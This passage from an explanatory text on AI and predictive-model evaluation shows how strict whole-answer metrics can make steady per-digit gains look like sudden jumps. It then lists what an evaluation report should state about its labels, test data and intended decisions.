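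Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If the test gives credit only when all ten are right, a steady improvement in single-digit accuracy looks like an abrupt improvement in the test score.

| Probability that each digit is right | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
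| 99% | 90.4% |

One reply was that the stricter metric is often the one that matters, since a bank balance with one wrong digit is wrong. In another, Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother metrics. The choice of metric can therefore create an apparent jump, but it does not explain every jump. Someone forecasting progress should look at the digit-level score as well as the whole-answer score, which is the one needed to decide whether to trust a model with accounts.

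### What an evaluation report should state about its label

METR's three estimates are useful even though none is robust, because a reader can see how much the result depends on one rule. An evaluation that reported only 11.3 hours or only 270 would have hidden this. For any predictive model, a report should give enough detail for readers to make a similar judgement:

- The construct and the exact label, stated separately, with the evidence that connects them.
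- The rule that produced each label, including the time window, the wording of any question to raters, and the treatment of missing, disputed or rule-breaking cases. If another reasonable rule would change the result, the report should give both results.
- How common the label is in the test data, because precision and AUPRC depend on it.
- Any overlap between the label and the model's inputs or training data. For a sepsis model, this includes measurements that help define sepsis. For a language model, it includes published solutions to the test problems.
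- Who checked the labels, how they chose the cases to check, and how many errors they found. An error rate among the hardest problems does not apply to all of them.
- Results on other relevant outcomes, broken down by groups for whom the label may have different errors.
- The decision that the model is meant to support, and any evidence that using it helps. Liu and colleagues cite a study of a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out of school, which found weak or no effects on pupils' success. Accurate labels would not have revealed that.
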